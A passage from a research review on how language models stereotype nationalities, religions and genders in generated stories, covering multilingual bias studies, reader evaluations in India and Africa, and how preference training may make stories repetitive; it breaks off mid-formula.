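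MiniMax M2.5 had the fewest harmful associations (20) and Gemini 3 Flash had the most (45). Each model had about 200 more that the raters didn't consider harmful. According to the paper's main results, 25% of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, although another passage gives 20%. Some appeared in all 23 models, such as the link between non-binary characters and creative jobs. McKenna and Tshuma likewise found that the township settings for Black African names were consistent across the four chatbots they tested. When models built by companies in different countries have the same associations, the most likely source is something the models share, such as similar training text.

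Many of the harmful associations concern class, but 14 of the 50 that the raters scored as most harmful involve a region, a religion or immigration. The table shows eight of these, and its first column gives the attribute that the prompt fixed.

| Attribute in the prompt | Attribute that became more common | Models (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Christian | High school education or less | 12 |
| Works in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 |
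| Jewish | Works in business, finance or law | 9 |
| Low income | Immigrant | 6 |
| From Oceania | High school education or less | 4 |
| Low income | From sub-Saharan Africa | 3 |
| From sub-Saharan Africa | Works in agriculture | 2 |
| Low income | Muslim | 1 |

In one of the two rows about Jewish characters, the prompt asks for someone in finance and the model makes that person Jewish. In the other, the prompt asks for a Jewish character and the model picks the job. The paper's text gives 12 models for the second, but its detailed list gives that number for the first.

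Some of the harmless associations contradict familiar stereotypes. Six models gave characters from sub-Saharan Africa more jobs in science and technology than other characters, while only two gave them more jobs in farming.

All the raters lived in the United Kingdom, and 90% were White. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a single country because raters from many countries would have disagreed more, and they describe the counts as lower bounds. British raters could easily miss a stereotype that is familiar only in India or Brazil. But they might also object to a link that people there consider harmless, so the counts are not necessarily too low for every language. The stories and associations are public, so other researchers can have people elsewhere rate them without generating new ones.

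### More capable models did no better

Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of bias. A typical BBQ question asks which of two people did something when the text doesn't give enough information to tell, so the correct answer is that nobody can know. In the story test, however, Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have had the highest number of harmful associations of the three Anthropic models, whose counts ranged from 21 to 38.

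These results are compatible because a model can decline to guess whether a Jewish man is rich and still make a character Jewish more often when the story calls for a banker. A test that examines answers one at a time would miss this pattern.

Larger models had about as many harmful associations as smaller ones, with medians of 34 for small models, 30 for medium and 33 for large. Models with higher scores on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, tended to have slightly more (a correlation of 0.48 across 21 models). This may be because more capable models follow the instruction to reveal details more closely, not because they are more prejudiced. More details would give the statistical tests more data and produce more associations of every kind. It would be fairer to compare the share of each model's associations that are harmful.

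Newer generations also show little sign of progress. In a separate analysis by language, the researchers counted a harmful association once for every language in which a model produced it. The total was 122 for GPT-4o, 133 for GPT-4.1 and 161 for GPT-5.4. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano had the lowest total of any model, at 67, and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest, at 304. This analysis has no minimum lift, so it includes weaker associations. Each model wrote only one story per prompt, so small gaps such as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 may be due to chance.

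The 23 models also rated how harmful the associations were. Their average ratings correlated fairly well with people's (0.62), but they rated associations with religion, immigration status and income as less harmful than people did. A model used to check its own stories may therefore miss some of these stereotypes. However, instructing a model to avoid stereotypes does seem to reduce them somewhat.

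### The prompt language changes who the characters are

The ten translations of a story prompt produce characters from different parts of the world. Among characters with a known region, 84% are South Asian when the prompt is in Hindi, 80% are Latin American when it is in Portuguese and 78% are European when it is in Ukrainian. In French, 31% are European and 24% North African. In English, Latin Americans (37%) are slightly more common than North Americans (33%).

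Central Asia and Oceania each account for 1.2% to 1.7% of the characters in every language. Each region is specified in 36 of the 2,844 prompts (about 1.3%), which is enough to explain nearly all of these characters. So the models almost never wrote characters from either region unless the prompt specified it.

The harmful associations also vary by language. For a typical model, about half of them appear in at most two of the ten languages. Models associate being a Latin American immigrant with having little education mostly in English, and rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages that the researchers connect with developing countries. The harmful associations are most similar in French, Italian and Dutch. A few, such as the association of women with office support jobs, appear in all ten languages.

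Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that a model's output reflects the prejudices of the place that the language suggests. To test this, they listed the majority and minority groups for each language in advance. They predicted that output in a given language would contain more harmful associations about that language's minorities than output in other languages, and fewer about its majority.

The results for minorities only partly support the prediction. Of the 26 tests with enough data, seven showed significantly more harmful associations about the minority, four showed significantly fewer, and 15 showed no significant difference. The increases were for Latin Americans and South Asians in English, sub-Saharan Africans and Jews in French, sub-Saharan Africans in Italian, Middle Easterners in Dutch, and Southeast Asians in Chinese. Muslims were the minority in eight of the tests, none of which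 showed a significant increase.

Group sizes could also explain some of this. If 3% of the characters are from the Middle East, there are few of them to analyse, and a real link may not reach statistical significance. If 84% are South Asian, hardly any trait can make South Asians much more common. The most associations should therefore appear for groups of intermediate size. The 15 tests about world regions, taking majorities and minorities together, fit this closely.

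| Group's share of the characters in that language | Number of tests | Harmful associations compared with other languages |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% to 4.0% | 6 | More in one test, no significant difference in five |
| 4.7% to 37.4% | 5 | More in all five |
| 47.5% to 66.7% | 2 | No significant difference |
| 79.5% to 83.6% | 2 | Fewer in both |

The researchers dropped the minimum lift from this analysis so that a group's size would not distort it, but statistical significance still depends on size. The two explanations are hard to separate because a language's best-known minorities also appear more often in its stories. Using only the stories whose prompts specify the group could separate them, because there are 36 of these per model in every language, regardless of how common the group is elsewhere.

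Christians are the main exception to the prediction. In all seven languages where the researchers listed them as the majority, the stories had more harmful associations about Christians, not fewer, and most of these concern poor education. In the English stories, 78% of the Christian characters have low incomes and 46% are Latin American, so Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that the word "Christian" brings in stereotypes about poor Latin American immigrants. This is plausible, although Latin Americans are common in the English stories generally. The result also shows that one attribute is hard to study alone, because the word "Christian" may also affect the income, job and birthplace a model gives a character.

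### Single nationalities in eight languages

*BIASEDTALES-ML* varies the nationality and the language separately, which makes it better suited to questions about nationality. In one prompt, a mother from Egypt says her family is working-class and Muslim and asks for a bedtime story for her six-year-old boy. The prompts cover every combination of 27 nationalities, six religions, two social classes, three words for the parent and three for the child, for a total of 2,916 prompts in each of eight languages. Because every nationality occurs equally often with every religion, researchers can separate the effects of the two. Three small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B) wrote five stories for each prompt.

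The main results, however, concern gender and class. The two 8B models used more words for warmth and closeness in stories for girls, in every language the researchers compared. In stories for boys, Qwen3 used more words for intellect, and Llama 3.1 used more words for taking action. "Market" and "diligent" were typical of stories for working-class families, while "creative" and "garden" were typical of stories for wealthy ones. Llama 3.1 8B also described characters as "obedient" and "diligent" more often in stories for Muslim families, while its descriptions in stories for Christian families were more affectionate and playful.

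The discussion of nationality is much shorter, and its only specific finding is that the smallest model linked Chinese families with hard work. The paper doesn't test whether the difference between, for example, Kenyan and German stories is the same in Arabic as in English.

Its method for gender could answer that question. For each language, the researchers listed how strongly each model linked different kinds of trait with boys or girls, and then compared the lists. Qwen3's lists were similar in most languages. Llama 3.1's English list had little in common with its lists for several other languages, and in some cases the associations tended to be reversed. Testing only in English would therefore have been a fair guide to Qwen3's associations in other languages, but not to Llama 3.1's.

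The 1B model showed almost no gender differences. The researchers attribute this to its limited vocabulary, since it kept repeating general phrases such as "family values". A weak model can look unbiased because it writes nearly the same story for everyone.

The Swahili results need particular caution. Only 49% of the texts requested in Swahili were recognisably in Swahili, compared with at least 95% for every other language. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 31%, which contradicts the paper's statement that the 8B models maintained high quality in all the languages. The poor Swahili output matters because languages with little training text are common in the countries that models may describe worst. Bhatt and colleagues studied stories in English and found that the countries whose stereotyped markers people rated as offensive mostly have such languages.

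### Haitian and French characters in Haitian Creole

Haitian Creole has more than 13 million speakers but little digital text. Clervilsson and Guo (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole*, asked a medium-sized model from the French company Mistral for stories about a day in a character's life. The prompts were in Creole and gave the character's first name and nationality, such as Dieudonné, a Haitian. They used 150 Haitian names and 150 French ones. The researchers chose Mistral because most other models they tried couldn't write more than a few coherent sentences in Creole.

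The model then picked out five adjectives for each story, and the researchers looked for ones that were unusually frequent for one nationality. The Haitian characters were "hardworking", "resilient", "generous" and "modest", while the French ones were "melancholic", "sensitive", "reserved" and "methodical". In one story, a Haitian called Wilson washes with water from a container and puts on a worn-out shirt and broken shoes. In another, a Frenchman called Hugo wakes with a slight headache after a night watching a film on his couch, and drinks black coffee without sugar.

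The language is the same in both sets of stories, so it can't explain the difference. The praise for resilience resembles what Cheng and colleagues found in 2023 in English portraits of Black women, but here it appears in a language whose readers would mostly be Haitian.

Weaker differences remained when the prompt mentioned only a dish or band the character likes. Characters who ate Haitian food were "resourceful" and "hardworking", but also "greedy" and "desperate". Those who ate French food were "delicate" and "gourmet".

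Clervilsson and Guo conclude that the French characters have a wider range of identities than the Haitian ones, but their lists of adjectives don't support this very well. "Melancholic", "nostalgic", "sensitive" and "delicate" are typical of the French characters whether the prompt gives a name, a dish or a musician. Only "hardworking" and "resistant" are typical of the Haitian characters in all three cases. By this measure, the French stories are at least as repetitive. The model seems to have a stereotype for each nationality, and the Haitian one involves more poverty.

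The researchers acknowledge that the same model wrote the stories and chose the adjectives, so it may have added some of the pattern when it described the characters. They also didn't test a Creole prompt that named no nationality or ethnicity, which would have shown whether the model writes about hardship whenever the prompt is in Creole.

### Sons and daughters in 35 countries

Researchers can also vary the country in a prompt to check whether a different bias is widespread. Muthukumarana and colleagues did this with gender in November 2026. They wrote each prompt from the point of view of a relative or other adult telling a bedtime story to a son or daughter, in a family that "descends from a rich culture in" one of 35 countries. They kept the country, storyteller and model the same and changed only the child's gender.

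The researchers counted words from two lists, one for agency (initiative and control) and one for communion (warmth and concern for others). Stories for sons had 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words than stories for daughters. In a 200-word story, the agency difference is only about half a word.

Both differences went in the same direction for all 35 countries, which suggests that naming a country doesn't remove the gender difference. Their size varied. Stories for sons had 0.4% more agency words for the Philippines and 16% more for Iran. They had 1.6% fewer communion words for India and 13% fewer for Japan. These figures don't show that Iranian stories have more agency words than Filipino ones, and the researchers didn't establish that the gender gap differs significantly between any two countries.

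The evidence is better for communion than for agency. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories, and their judgements of warmth correlated well with the word counts (0.67). For agency, the correlation was 0.25, which could easily be due to chance. The word counts also include every character, and the child who hears the story may not resemble the hero.

The newest of the 16 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the largest estimated gender difference. Its ratio of agency words to communion words was about 49% higher for sons than for daughters, compared with 16% for all the models together. For the older Mistral 7B, the difference was 2.5% and not clearly different from zero.

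### Which models remain untested

How recent the evidence is depends on the question. The table shows some of the newest models in the main comparisons so far.

| What the researchers compared | Newest models |
|---|---|
| Whether stories for different nationalities share a plot or template | GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Which nationalities get the subordinated role | GPT-4.1 Nano |
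| Metaphors from different countries | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Traits linked with regions, religions and immigrants | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Gender differences in stories for 35 countries | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

The evidence on plots and roles comes from models that were small or already old by 2026. A model such as GPT-5.4 could plausibly write more varied plots for different nationalities while still making the same links between religion and jobs, because the tests for plots and for those links measure different things.

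None of these comparisons includes stories from a model known to date from the second half of 2026, so they don't show whether the successors of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro behave the same way. Other researchers may have tested such models. Muthukumarana and colleagues did use one newer model, which they call "GPT Astra-6" (presumably OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), but only to judge the 50 pairs of stories, and its agreement with the human judges was limited.

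## When is a difference a stereotype or an error?

Counting the differences between stories doesn't show which differences are faults. Someone who asks for a Kenyan story usually wants it to be recognisably Kenyan, and a story that could equally be set in Ohio doesn't fully meet the request. When the names, food and setting change with the nationality, the model may have done what the user asked.

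### Differences that users want

Many tests of fairness check whether a model treats all groups alike. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that researchers rely too heavily on these tests, partly because they are easy to run and require no knowledge of a group's history. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) points out that identical treatment can lead to serious factual errors. A model that gave every country the same national day would be wrong about nearly all of them.

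Treating groups differently can also be a mistake. According to *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, doing so in the wrong situation is unfair and makes the differences between groups look fixed. Whether a story should differ depends partly on how the prompt mentions identity, since someone who requests "a Kenyan story" wants something Kenyan, while someone who requests "a story for a Kenyan child" may not.

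A cliché can be acceptable in one story but a problem when it recurs across many. Most users see only one story, so a Tajik parent who asks for a bedtime story and gets one set in the mountains has little reason to complain. But other Tajik parents get stories set in the mountains too. A human author who always writes about mountains is one author among many, while a popular chatbot may give much the same story to everyone who asks.

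### Four kinds of fault

The simplest fault is a false detail. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), members of five African communities checked generated stories about their own communities. A Xhosa reader from South Africa found a story that described *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, as a food, and commented that "this is not an error a human storyteller would make."

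A true detail can also become a stereotype if it appears so often that it stands for the whole group, as mountains do in the stories that Rooein and colleagues collected for Tajik parents. A plot can become a stereotype in the same way, such as the return to tradition that Rettberg and Wigers found in stories for many countries.

A third fault is giving a group demeaning roles. In the stories that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, for example, American doctors treat Guatemalan and Haitian patients. The fourth is leaving a group out. Unless the prompt specified Central Asians, they hardly appeared in the stories that Le Jeune and colleagues collected.

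A false detail is the only one of these faults that readers can reliably spot in a single story. One Guatemalan character with a heart condition isn't demeaning, and no single story can include everybody. Praise for resilience is a stereotype only when it recurs across stories.

### What Indian readers objected to

The most detailed study of faults in individual stories, *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), comes from India. It began with nine people in three focus groups and another 15 in individual surveys, all recruited through one academic institution. The participants read GPT-4 stories about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life in the places they came from, and marked whatever seemed wrong. The researchers sorted the comments into seven categories.

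| Category | Example from a story | The reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest in Maharashtra wears a *mundavalya* | Only the bride and groom wear one |
| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune are decorated for a wedding | No single wedding would take over a whole city |
| Cliché | Filter coffee is a staple in every South Indian household | Many people there prefer tea |
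| Oversimplification | A meal of "Kolkata fish curry" | Fish dishes there have their own names |
| Factual error | A character visits a certain market in Guntur | The market doesn't exist |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | An aunt is called "Phuphaji" | The word means an uncle |
| Logical error | A temple priest is called Father Thomas | A priest with that title would be in a church |

The participants often objected to details that were accurate. One objected to a meal of *rajma chawal* (beans and rice) and *sarson ka saag* (mustard greens) in Amritsar because people there don't usually eat the two together, though both are typical of the region. Another concluded, "I would say the writer is not from India," because the stories described what a place is known for rather than what living there is like.

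For the main study, Bhagat and colleagues recruited 108 people from 71 cities, towns and villages, who between them spoke 13 Indian languages natively. Each person read five stories of about 1,000 words set in a place they knew well, some in English and some in their own language. Six models wrote the 540 stories. The readers marked 2,925 misrepresentations, an average of 5.4 per story, or one for every five sentences, and 88% of the stories had at least one.

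The 88% figure includes grammatical mistakes and lapses of logic as well as errors about culture. Only one person read each story, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed. The readers' task was to find faults, and they had no human-written stories to check in the same way. A careful reader would probably object to something in many 1,000-word human stories too.

### Error rates by language and place

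The comparisons between languages are more informative than the overall rate, because readers had the same instructions for every language. Bhagat and colleagues grouped the languages by how much digital text exists in them.

| Language of the story | All misrepresentations, compared with English | Cultural inaccuracies per story |
|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.8 |
| Hindi, Bengali, Nepali, Tamil | 56% more | 0.7 |
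| Telugu, Marathi, Gujarati, Punjabi, Kannada, Odia, Malayalam, Sindhi, Urdu | Four times as many | 0.4 |

Most of the increase comes from bad grammar, misspellings and wrong words. Cultural inaccuracies became less common. The researchers think this is because the non-English stories had fewer cultural items, such as foods, clothes and rituals.

The drop in cultural items can't be the whole explanation for the drop in inaccuracies. The median number of cultural items was only 11 lower in the third group of languages than in English, and the average story had about 69. The number of items therefore fell by roughly a sixth, while the inaccuracies halved. Perhaps readers who had to mark many language errors paid less attention to customs. The models may also have chosen safer details in these languages.

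The size of the place made a smaller difference. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people typically had one more misrepresentation than stories set in cities of over a million. Cultural and factual errors increased the most, which suggests that the models had less information about small towns, or at least used it less well. Aya 32B was the only model without this pattern.

### Fewer errors can mean fewer details

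A model can avoid errors about a culture by hardly mentioning it. The table shows the average number of cultural items in each model's stories, the share of them that readers marked as wrong, and how relatable readers found the stories on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Cultural items per story | Share marked as wrong | Relatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
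| Gemma 3 27B | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| Aya 32B | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |

Llama 3.3 had the fewest misrepresentations per story (3.5), but it also used by far the fewest cultural items and got a larger share of them wrong than Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4.1. Bhagat and colleagues see a trade-off between generic stories and inaccurate ones. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since Gemini used the most cultural items and got the smallest share of them wrong. Google has since released newer models, which may do better still.

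Errors also explain only about 7% of the variation in how relatable the stories were rated, because the correlation between the number of misrepresentations and the rating was −0.27 (0.27 squared is about 0.07). Removing every error might therefore still leave many stories that Indian readers don't recognise as being about people like them.

### Models often know the customs they get wrong

The models may make these errors because they don't know the facts. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues turned the readers' objections into quiz questions. One story about a wedding feast in the state of Odisha included *pakhala*, a fermented rice dish that people don't typically serve at weddings. The corresponding question is which of the dishes *dalma*, *pakhala* and *chhena poda* is not typical of wedding feasts there. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, and 61 people checked and corrected them. The final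 set has 568 questions in English and 1,115 in Indian languages.

On average, the six models answered 77% of the English questions correctly and 60% of the non-English ones. The averages were almost the same, at 76% and 60%, in a more direct test that used only questions from each model's own stories. GPT-4.1, for example, correctly answered 76% of the English questions about its own errors.

Guessing accounts for some of the 76%, because about 43% of the English questions are true-or-false or multiple-choice. If the multiple-choice questions have three options each, random guessing would answer about 17% of the whole English set correctly. Correcting for this lowers the 76% only to a little over 70%. Some of the expected answers are also uncertain. When two people independently checked whether a question's expected answer was correct, they agreed 82% of the time.

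The researchers conclude that the models have much of the relevant knowledge but fail to use it when they write stories. A quiz question makes the knowledge easier to use because it directs the model to the detail that needs checking, such as whether *pakhala* is a suitable dish for a wedding. A request for a story about a wedding doesn't point to that detail.

A high score on a quiz about customs is therefore weak evidence that a model will describe them correctly in fiction. Adding more facts to the training data would probably prevent only a minority of the errors in English. Missing knowledge seems to matter more in the Indian languages, where the models answered about 40% of the questions incorrectly. Aya 32B, a model designed to be multilingual, was wrong on 63% of the questions from its own stories in those languages.

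### Correct details in the wrong story

A story can also fail when most of its details are correct. Ochieng and colleagues recruited 19 people from five communities: the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo of Kenya, the Xhosa of South Africa, and speakers of Xichangana in Mozambique. The participants read 199 short illustrated stories generated by seven models about everyday life with diabetes. They marked 9,386 words and phrases that influenced their judgement, and 86% fitted the community, compared with 74% of details in the pictures.

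The prompts for these stories were much longer than most in this field. Each gave 28 attributes of an invented person, such as a name, religion and province, which people from the communities had checked in advance. Some of the fitting details may therefore come from the prompt. The percentages also leave out anything the readers didn't think worth marking.

The Kenyan examples show why even "Kenyan" can be too broad a label. In one story, a Kikuyu name appeared among details from other cultures, and a reader felt that it had been "thrown in". Kikuyu, Luo and Xhosa readers found *sadza*, a Zimbabwean food, in stories that were supposed to be about their own cultures. Other stories had no errors but hardly any specific details, and a Xhosa reader called one "a story anybody from any culture could narrate".

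### What writers found when they used a model

Professional writers have complained about both too much difference and too little. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing app from Google DeepMind that plans a story scene by scene and then drafts the script. The researchers interviewed 18 experts and held three-hour sessions in which 25 writers used the app, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash at the time.

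Four writers quoted in the paper found that characters were white unless the writer specified otherwise. One deliberately gave no indication of who the people were, and they came out white and middle class. Another avoided describing a character and used gender-neutral terms, but the app kept turning the character into "a 40 something white male". The paper doesn't report how many of the 25 writers noticed this or checked for it.

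A comedian and playwright from Kazakhstan and the UK asked the app to make a character Muslim. The app gave the character "a generic Muslim name" and changed nothing else in the story. The writer also wanted an older woman to be sassy, like many Central Asian women the writer knows, but the app kept making her bland. The writer suspected this was to avoid causing offence.

These reports show why removing every difference would also fail. If the default character is white and middle class, and asking for a Muslim character changes only the name, the writer doesn't get the change they asked for, even though no stereotype is visible and a test comparing the two versions would find them almost identical.

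A story about a Muslim accountant who solves a fraud may have no reason to mention religion, and adding a headscarf and a mosque to every such story would be stereotyping. But this writer was revising an existing story, so it was reasonable to expect the request to change more than the name. A good human collaborator might have asked what the character's faith meant to her, or suggested setting the dinner scene during Ramadan.

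Some experts thought the problem extends to plot structure. A professor of literature contrasted Aristotle's *Poetics*, which emphasises cause and effect, with the *Natya Shastra*, an ancient Indian treatise on drama that approaches plot more through emotion. Participants warned that non-Western storytelling could end up as decoration on a Western framework, which is close to what Bhatt and colleagues call templated localization. In this case, the app itself may be partly responsible, because its planning method comes from Western guides to screenwriting and narrative, although Mirowski and colleagues tried to keep only elements found in most cultures.

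### How much do human stories differ by country?

Stories by people from different countries also have a lot in common, so similarity between countries doesn't necessarily mean a model has failed. *Probing Narrative Morals* (Mitran, Wu and Piper, 2025) analysed English versions of 2,697 folk tales from 55 countries. For every tale, GPT-4o answered 16 questions about the main character's actions, such as whether the character cares for others or cheats. The questions cover five moral themes (authority, care, fairness, loyalty and purity), each in a positive and a negative form.

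About a third of the 90 regional averages (nine regions, each with ten scores) differed significantly from the worldwide averages. Chance alone would produce four or five such differences, so most of them are probably real. Asian and Slavic tales scored higher on several positive themes, and African and Oceanic tales scored higher on several negative ones.

The tales were also less cheerful than earlier research suggested. In 2023, Wu, Wang and Mihalcea used word lists and found that folk tales teach mostly by good example. With this method, a common character can be counted as a moral message, because words like "father" and "emperor" count towards authority. Mitran and colleagues found that 55% of main characters were portrayed positively and 26% neutrally, with no significant difference between regions. After correcting for GPT-4o's tendency to over-detect moral content, they found no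 general preference for positive themes over negative ones.

These results are only a rough guide to how much human stories vary. The collection has 603 Germanic tales but only 76 from Africa and 32 from South America, and all of them are in English. The five people who checked GPT-4o's answers were students from North America, and they agreed moderately with one another. GPT-4o agreed with them least about authority and purity, which may depend most on local customs. Folk tales from the 1800s are also a poor guide to what novelists in Kenya, for example, would write today.

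The best comparison would give the same prompt to a model and to writers from the country the prompt names. No such study seems to exist. Rathore comes closest, but the authentic Indian texts it uses are an epic, classical poems and old folk tales, not responses to the same prompt. Rathore also found that prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali produced texts less similar to the authentic ones than English prompts did. For the Rajasthani epic, the similarity fell from 0.73 to 0.47. But the authentic passages were in English translation, and the program that measured similarity was trained mainly on English and other widely used languages, so the drop may reflect the method more than the stories.

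Other studies compare models with human authors but don't focus on nationality. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) compared 250 stories by online workers with 80 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) found that generated characters are more stylised and symbolic than human-written ones. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that human stories are still more original and surprising. These studies don't show whether Kenyan authors mention markets, grandmothers and acacia trees less often than a model does. If they mention them just as often, it would be hard to call the model's habit a stereotype.

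### Who should judge?

An expert whom Mirowski and colleagues interviewed thought that "someone from the culture itself" should do the evaluation. The argument is strongest for false details, since few outsiders would know that only the bride and groom wear a *mundavalya*. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) argues more broadly that there is no single correct verdict on an image of a culture, because what people see in it depends on their own experience. It therefore recommends that researchers work with the communities shown in the images.

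Insiders don't always agree, though. Ochieng and colleagues had participants score each story from 0 to 100 and measured agreement within each community, with 1 being perfect agreement. It was 0.81 among Hausa readers, between 0.60 and 0.63 among Luo, Xhosa and Kikuyu readers, and 0.33 among Xichangana readers. The last figure is low partly because those readers gave nearly all the stories poor scores, so there was little difference between stories for them to agree on.

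An insider's objection can also be debatable. One Indian participant marked a camel ride into the desert beyond Jodhpur's edge as a factual error, saying there was no desert there, though guidebooks commonly place the city on the edge of the Thar Desert. Another participant objected to a wedding ritual called *Kashi Yatra* as foreign to their culture, but it is a custom at some South Indian weddings, so the story may have been accurate for other families in the same area.

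Language models are unreliable substitutes for insiders. Five of them, including GPT-5.5, scored the stories that Ochieng and colleagues collected. Their scores correlated strongly with those of the Luo readers (0.82 to 0.89) but weakly with those of the Xhosa readers (0.26 to 0.40). The Xichangana readers gave an average score of 24.5, while the models' averages were in the 60s. Those stories were in fluent Portuguese, but one reader noticed that the grammar sounded Brazilian rather than Mozambican. In another story, a character wore a hat to a hospital appointment, which a reader considered disrespectful. The models may have missed such faults.

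This comparison doesn't show how human outsiders would have judged the stories. The harm ratings that Le Jeune and colleagues collected don't show this either, because all their raters lived in the United Kingdom. The offensiveness ratings that Bhatt and colleagues used don't help, because they concern words outside any story. A direct test would have Luo, Kikuyu and British readers judge the same Luo stories.

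Insiders who read only stories about their own community can also miss differences between groups. A Luo reader can tell that a meal is wrong but can't tell from Luo stories alone whether Norwegian characters get better jobs. Finding demeaning roles and missing groups requires counting across many groups, which anyone can do. But the people a role depicts should have a say in whether it is demeaning.

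### Do the stories affect readers?

No experiment seems to have measured how generated stories about different nationalities affect the people who read them. Ochieng and colleagues say they didn't test whether a better cultural fit improves readers' understanding or trust, or changes their behaviour. Bhagat and colleagues collected relatability ratings, which record what readers thought of a story but not whether it changed their view of anyone. Claims that these stories spread prejudice or harm children's self-image therefore rest on research about other kinds of stereotype.

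Rathore describes an experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha in which Indian and American participants wrote about cultural topics with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions raised the similarity between the two groups' texts from 0.48 to 0.54, mostly because the Indian participants wrote more like Americans. This shows that a model can influence how people write about their own culture, but people who only read a model's text, without having to accept or reject each phrase, may respond differently.

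An experiment on readers would need more than one story per person, because three of the four faults appear only across many stories. Researchers could give one group of children 20 generated stories about Kenya, a second group 20 stories by Kenyan authors, and a third group 20 generated stories with every factual error corrected. They could then ask all the children what they think a Kenyan child's home, school and parents are like. If the third group still believed that nearly all Kenyans live in villages, the cause would be the repetition rather than the errors.

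## What causes the differences, and what reduces them?

Even if every false detail were corrected, many stories would still be about the same village, grandmother and festival. Researchers have proposed causes for this repetition at three stages, but have tested only some of those causes. During pretraining, a model learns from an enormous collection of web pages and books. During post-training, its developers teach it to behave like an assistant, using sample answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and rules about what to avoid. Finally, when a user writes a prompt, the model invents whatever the prompt leaves open.

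### Text written by outsiders

Much of a model's training text about a country may come from foreigners, such as travel writers and news reporters. Such text would teach the model what a place is famous for, but not much about living there. One Indian reader had this complaint about the stories in *TALES*. This explanation is a conjecture. A direct test would need two models trained in the same way, except that one's text about Kenya came mainly from foreign guidebooks and the other's mainly from Kenyan novels and newspapers.

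*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about the causes. It examines features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that respond to a particular subject. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the features most specific to France, Italy and Spain mostly concern food and national culture, while those most specific to Russia concern sanctions and international relations. The researchers suggest that the training text presents Russia mainly through geopolitics. However, an automated system wrote the feature descriptions, and a feature labelled "sanctions" might respond to anything Russian.

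The language of the prompt can also affect how specific a model's writing is to a country. For *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), Tonga, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write statements about each country's everyday customs, in English and in the country's own language. Native speakers judged 57% of the English statements about Egypt to be specific to the country, compared with 13% of the Arabic ones. The figures were 81% in English and 59% in Chinese for China, and about the same in both languages for Indonesia (40% in English and 42% in Indonesian). The Egyptian result might mean that GPT-4o learned about Egypt mostly from sources other than Egyptians writing in Arabic, though these could include Egyptians writing in English. GPT-4o may also simply follow complicated instructions better in English.

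### Eleven words in 88% of the stories

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) provides more direct evidence that post-training makes stories repetitive. Four models each wrote 5,000 stories in response to requests such as "Write a story", with no further details. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a version of OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

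Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contain at least one of 11 words: three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), one place (lighthouse) and seven occupations (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor). About half of the stories have a lighthouse, and 56% of Claude's are called "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

The frequency of the words in human writing doesn't fully explain these patterns in the models' stories. The table shows how often some of the words occur per million words of text. The last two columns cover only OLMo 3, whose training data is public.

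| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in the pretraining text | Stories in the post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| clockmaker | 108 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

In the post-training data, the share of stories with at least one of the 11 words rises from stage to stage. It is 3.0% in the sample answers that the model learns to imitate, 8.0% in the preference data (pairs of answers with one marked as better), and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning, where the model gets scores for its own attempts.

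Hamilton and Mimno therefore point to preference data as a likely source. But even 10.9% is far below 88.3%, so word frequency in the data can't explain the result unless something amplifies it. The researchers also counted words only in the preferred answer of each pair, while preference training teaches a model the difference between the two answers. If Elias appears equally often in the rejected answers, the pairs don't train the model to favour that name.

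Earlier research on single words found a similar mismatch. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) reports that words ChatGPT overuses in scientific abstracts are much rarer in the kinds of text it probably learned from. An initial check didn't support the popular theory that these words come from the varieties of English used by the people who rate its answers, such as Nigerian English.

### How a slight preference can become a habit

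Preference training can amplify a pattern greatly, as a standard result about the method shows. If training worked perfectly, the odds of a lighthouse story would change as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(d/β)

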